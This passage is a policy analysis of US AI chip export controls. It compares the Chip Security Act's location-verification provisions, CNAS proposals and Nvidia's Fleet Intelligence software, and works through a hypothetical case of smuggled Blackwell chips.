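How much this matters depends on how long companies get for repairs. In the earlier example, 100,000 exported chips produced 5,950 failed checks, most of them false alarms. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. If all ten did nothing but follow up failed checks, each would have almost 600 to explain after every round. They would also have to write the rules, process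 license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The rule would therefore have to give companies enough time to clear up ordinary faults themselves.

The $12 million doesn't include what chipmakers would spend. The budget office doesn't count a new licensing condition as a mandate on private firms, because exporters of these chips already need a license and the law does not presume that BIS will approve one. The only private mandate it counts is a duty on companies without licenses to give the department information on request. It expects this duty to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant mandate, but that estimate doesn't cover what location checks would cost industry.

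CNAS wanted better security to lead to looser controls, and the bill's drafters adopted the idea in the May 2025 text, which includes a finding that security mechanisms could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. But the finding doesn't entitle any buyer to a license, and the budget office expects BIS to deny more licenses under the bill.

Another provision would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with verifying a treaty later. CNAS's June 2025 plan left the record with the chip designer. A government record would give auditors a list that the owner cannot edit, but it would weaken the Action Fund's assurance to foreign customers that location data would stay with companies.

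### Later deadlines and a weaker duty

The committee's text gives the Commerce Department more time than the original bill did. The last column is based on the bill becoming law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 text | Text approved in March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a chip security mechanism | 180 days | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year | 31 December 2027 |
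| Assess further safeguards | One year | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Require the safeguards that the Secretary finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure is to blame for the longer deadlines. A year does seem generous for a timed check. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but it fits with the location software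 Nvidia had demonstrated a year earlier.

The assessment is the one place where CNAS's more ambitious designs could return. It would cover further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfer of chips. Four years from enactment to a requirement is about the upper end of CNAS's estimate for developing secure hardware, so the schedule is not unreasonable for tamper-evident enclosures or better protection of keys. The change from "shall" to "may" seems more serious than the delay, because a Secretary could find a safeguard appropriate, let the two years pass and never require it. A Secretary who wanted to require an operating license could not use the bill to do so, because of the clause on functionality.

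### The bill's course through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Earlier that month, the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the China committee, said the bill was in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using location verification to keep AI chips out of countries of concern. But the plan did not call for requiring location verification, and a year later the administration had still not publicly taken a position on the bill.

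Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, a report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) cited several sources who expected the Chip Security Act to be in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of a bill. They also expected the amendment to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

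By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Accounts from November differ on what the Senate's version contained. VOA reported that it already had provisions from several of four chip bills but did not specify which bills. A day later, Newsroom America described the Chip Security Act as still under consideration for the Senate's text.

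On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the bill. If the House and Senate do not pass identical text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Its prospects look fairly good. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65 percent. But Steinhauser favors such measures, and this one might not be among those that pass. Congress also has a recent record of dropping chip rules at the last moment. A year earlier, it dropped a bill to give American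 buyers priority for AI chips from the final defense bill, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

### What Nvidia's software can establish

On 30 November, without waiting for the vote, Nvidia announced a Fleet Intelligence requirement for some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States. It also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

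The software provides stronger evidence about newer chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but adds cryptographic attestation only for the newer two. Attestation lets Nvidia check that a chip is genuine and its configuration intact. For Hopper chips, which include the H100, Nvidia would have to rely more on reports from a program on the customer's own server.

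Attestation establishes which chip is responding, but not where it is. The software uses server data and communication delays to determine location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement will take effect. A delay measured against the physical limit on signal speed in fiber would be strong evidence of location, whereas an estimate based on typical internet speeds would be easier to fool. Buyers and BIS need to know which method Nvidia uses.

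Nvidia holds the data, but World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* stresses that the software does not automatically alert the company to smuggling. Customers use it to produce evidence of compliance, which supports government audits and Nvidia's own visits. In CNAS's plan, by contrast, the designer looks for missing chips and tells BIS about them. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures, so it is unclear what would happen to a cloud company whose servers stopped reporting.

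One likely penalty is the loss of partner status. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Losing that status would hurt a company that plans to keep buying, but a front company that wants one shipment doesn't need it and may not call itself a cloud provider.

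Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. For comparison, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to China alone in the six months to May 2026. The owners of the 100,000 GPUs installed the software before Nvidia required anyone to, so they are probably among the customers least likely to smuggle. The figure is good evidence that the software runs at scale, but it can't be used to estimate how many diverted chips the software would catch.

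The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, give Nvidia another use for its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can help show which data center holds a chip, but not who the data center's customers are, so Nvidia has been asking cloud companies for assurances that restricted firms will not use their chips remotely, according to CNBC sources cited by World Journal.

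eTeknix adds that Nvidia had already limited the percentage of a provider's GPUs that could go to Chinese AI development. A percentage limit is only as reliable as the count of the whole fleet. With a limit of 10 percent, for example, a provider that claims 10,000 chips could rent out 1,000. If it had secretly sold 4,000 of them, the correct limit would be 600.

The table compares both schemes with the location checks that Grunewald and Fist proposed for CNAS in June 2025:

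| Feature | CNAS plan | Chip Security Act, approved text | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Buyers of exported AI chips, by choice unless BIS requires it | Companies that export or transfer covered chips abroad | Some overseas AI cloud companies; optional for others |
| Evidence of location | Timed replies signed by the chip | Timed checks, audits or declarations, as the Commerce Department chooses | Server data and network delay, plus Nvidia's site visits |
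| Timing | Within a month of shipping, then regularly | The Commerce Department decides | Close to real time while the software runs |
| Who holds the data | Chip designer | Companies, and perhaps a Commerce Department register | Nvidia, with evidence for BIS audits |
| After a failed check | Designer investigates and tells BIS about sizable batches | Company reports to BIS after time for repairs | No announced procedure |
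| Data on the chip's use | None | None required | Power, utilization, memory and more |
| Power to slow or stop the chip | None | The bill cannot require it | None |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects the most information but so far comes with the weakest duty to act on it, while the Chip Security Act would collect the least and impose the strongest duty.

### The Blackwell chips in Shanghai

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a data center in Shanghai held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. One rack of Nvidia's NVL72 system holds the same number, so this may have been a single large machine. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia's chips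 into China.

A hypothetical timeline shows what each mechanism might have revealed about such a rack. Suppose a company in Malaysia receives the rack on day 0 and ships it out on day 40, and its new owner in Shanghai switches it on just after day 60.

| Mechanism | First sign of trouble | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| Company declaration | Never, if the company lies | Nothing |
| Announced yearly audit | Day 365 | The rack is missing, unless the company shows them a substitute |
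| Timed check every 30 days | Day 60 | The chips have stopped answering |
| Fleet Intelligence, installed | Day 40 | The server has gone offline |
| Fleet Intelligence, not installed | Never | Nothing |

Fleet Intelligence gives the earliest sign that chips are missing, provided that somebody watches for chips that stop reporting. But a rack can also stop reporting because it is being repaired, so a visit would not seem justified until the rack had been out of contact for a week or two. By then it could be most of the way to Shanghai. A monthly timed check has the same weakness with small batches. The designer will notice if 2,400 chips vanish together, but 72 might not count as the "sizable" batch that CNAS would have it report to BIS.

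None of these methods would have pointed to Shanghai, because a smuggler has no reason to leave the software running there. If he left it running by mistake, the response delay would show that the chips were much farther from Singapore than Malaysia is. Otherwise, investigators would learn only that the chips had left Malaysia or that something had stopped them from responding. The Commerce Department's optional register would become useful after someone found the rack, because investigators could use the chips' identities to trace them to the company that took delivery.

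The bill could hardly have caught the real chips, even if Congress had passed the original version on the day Huizenga introduced it. The 180 days would have run until 11 November 2025, and any Blackwell chip exported before the rule took effect could have left without a check. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026 and was still optional for most customers when Bloomberg published its report. Until then, BIS and Nvidia had to rely on license reviews, customer vetting and site visits.

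An operating license could have made the rack useless in Shanghai if the issuer had tied each renewal to a location check. In the hypothetical timeline, the chips would pass the check on day 30 and receive a license for another 30 days. They would miss the next check on day 60, the license would expire, and the rack would not work when the new owner switched it on. Foster's start-up rule could have led to such an arrangement, but it would still have needed a lock strong enough to resist an owner who could take the rack apart, and no chipmaker has built one.
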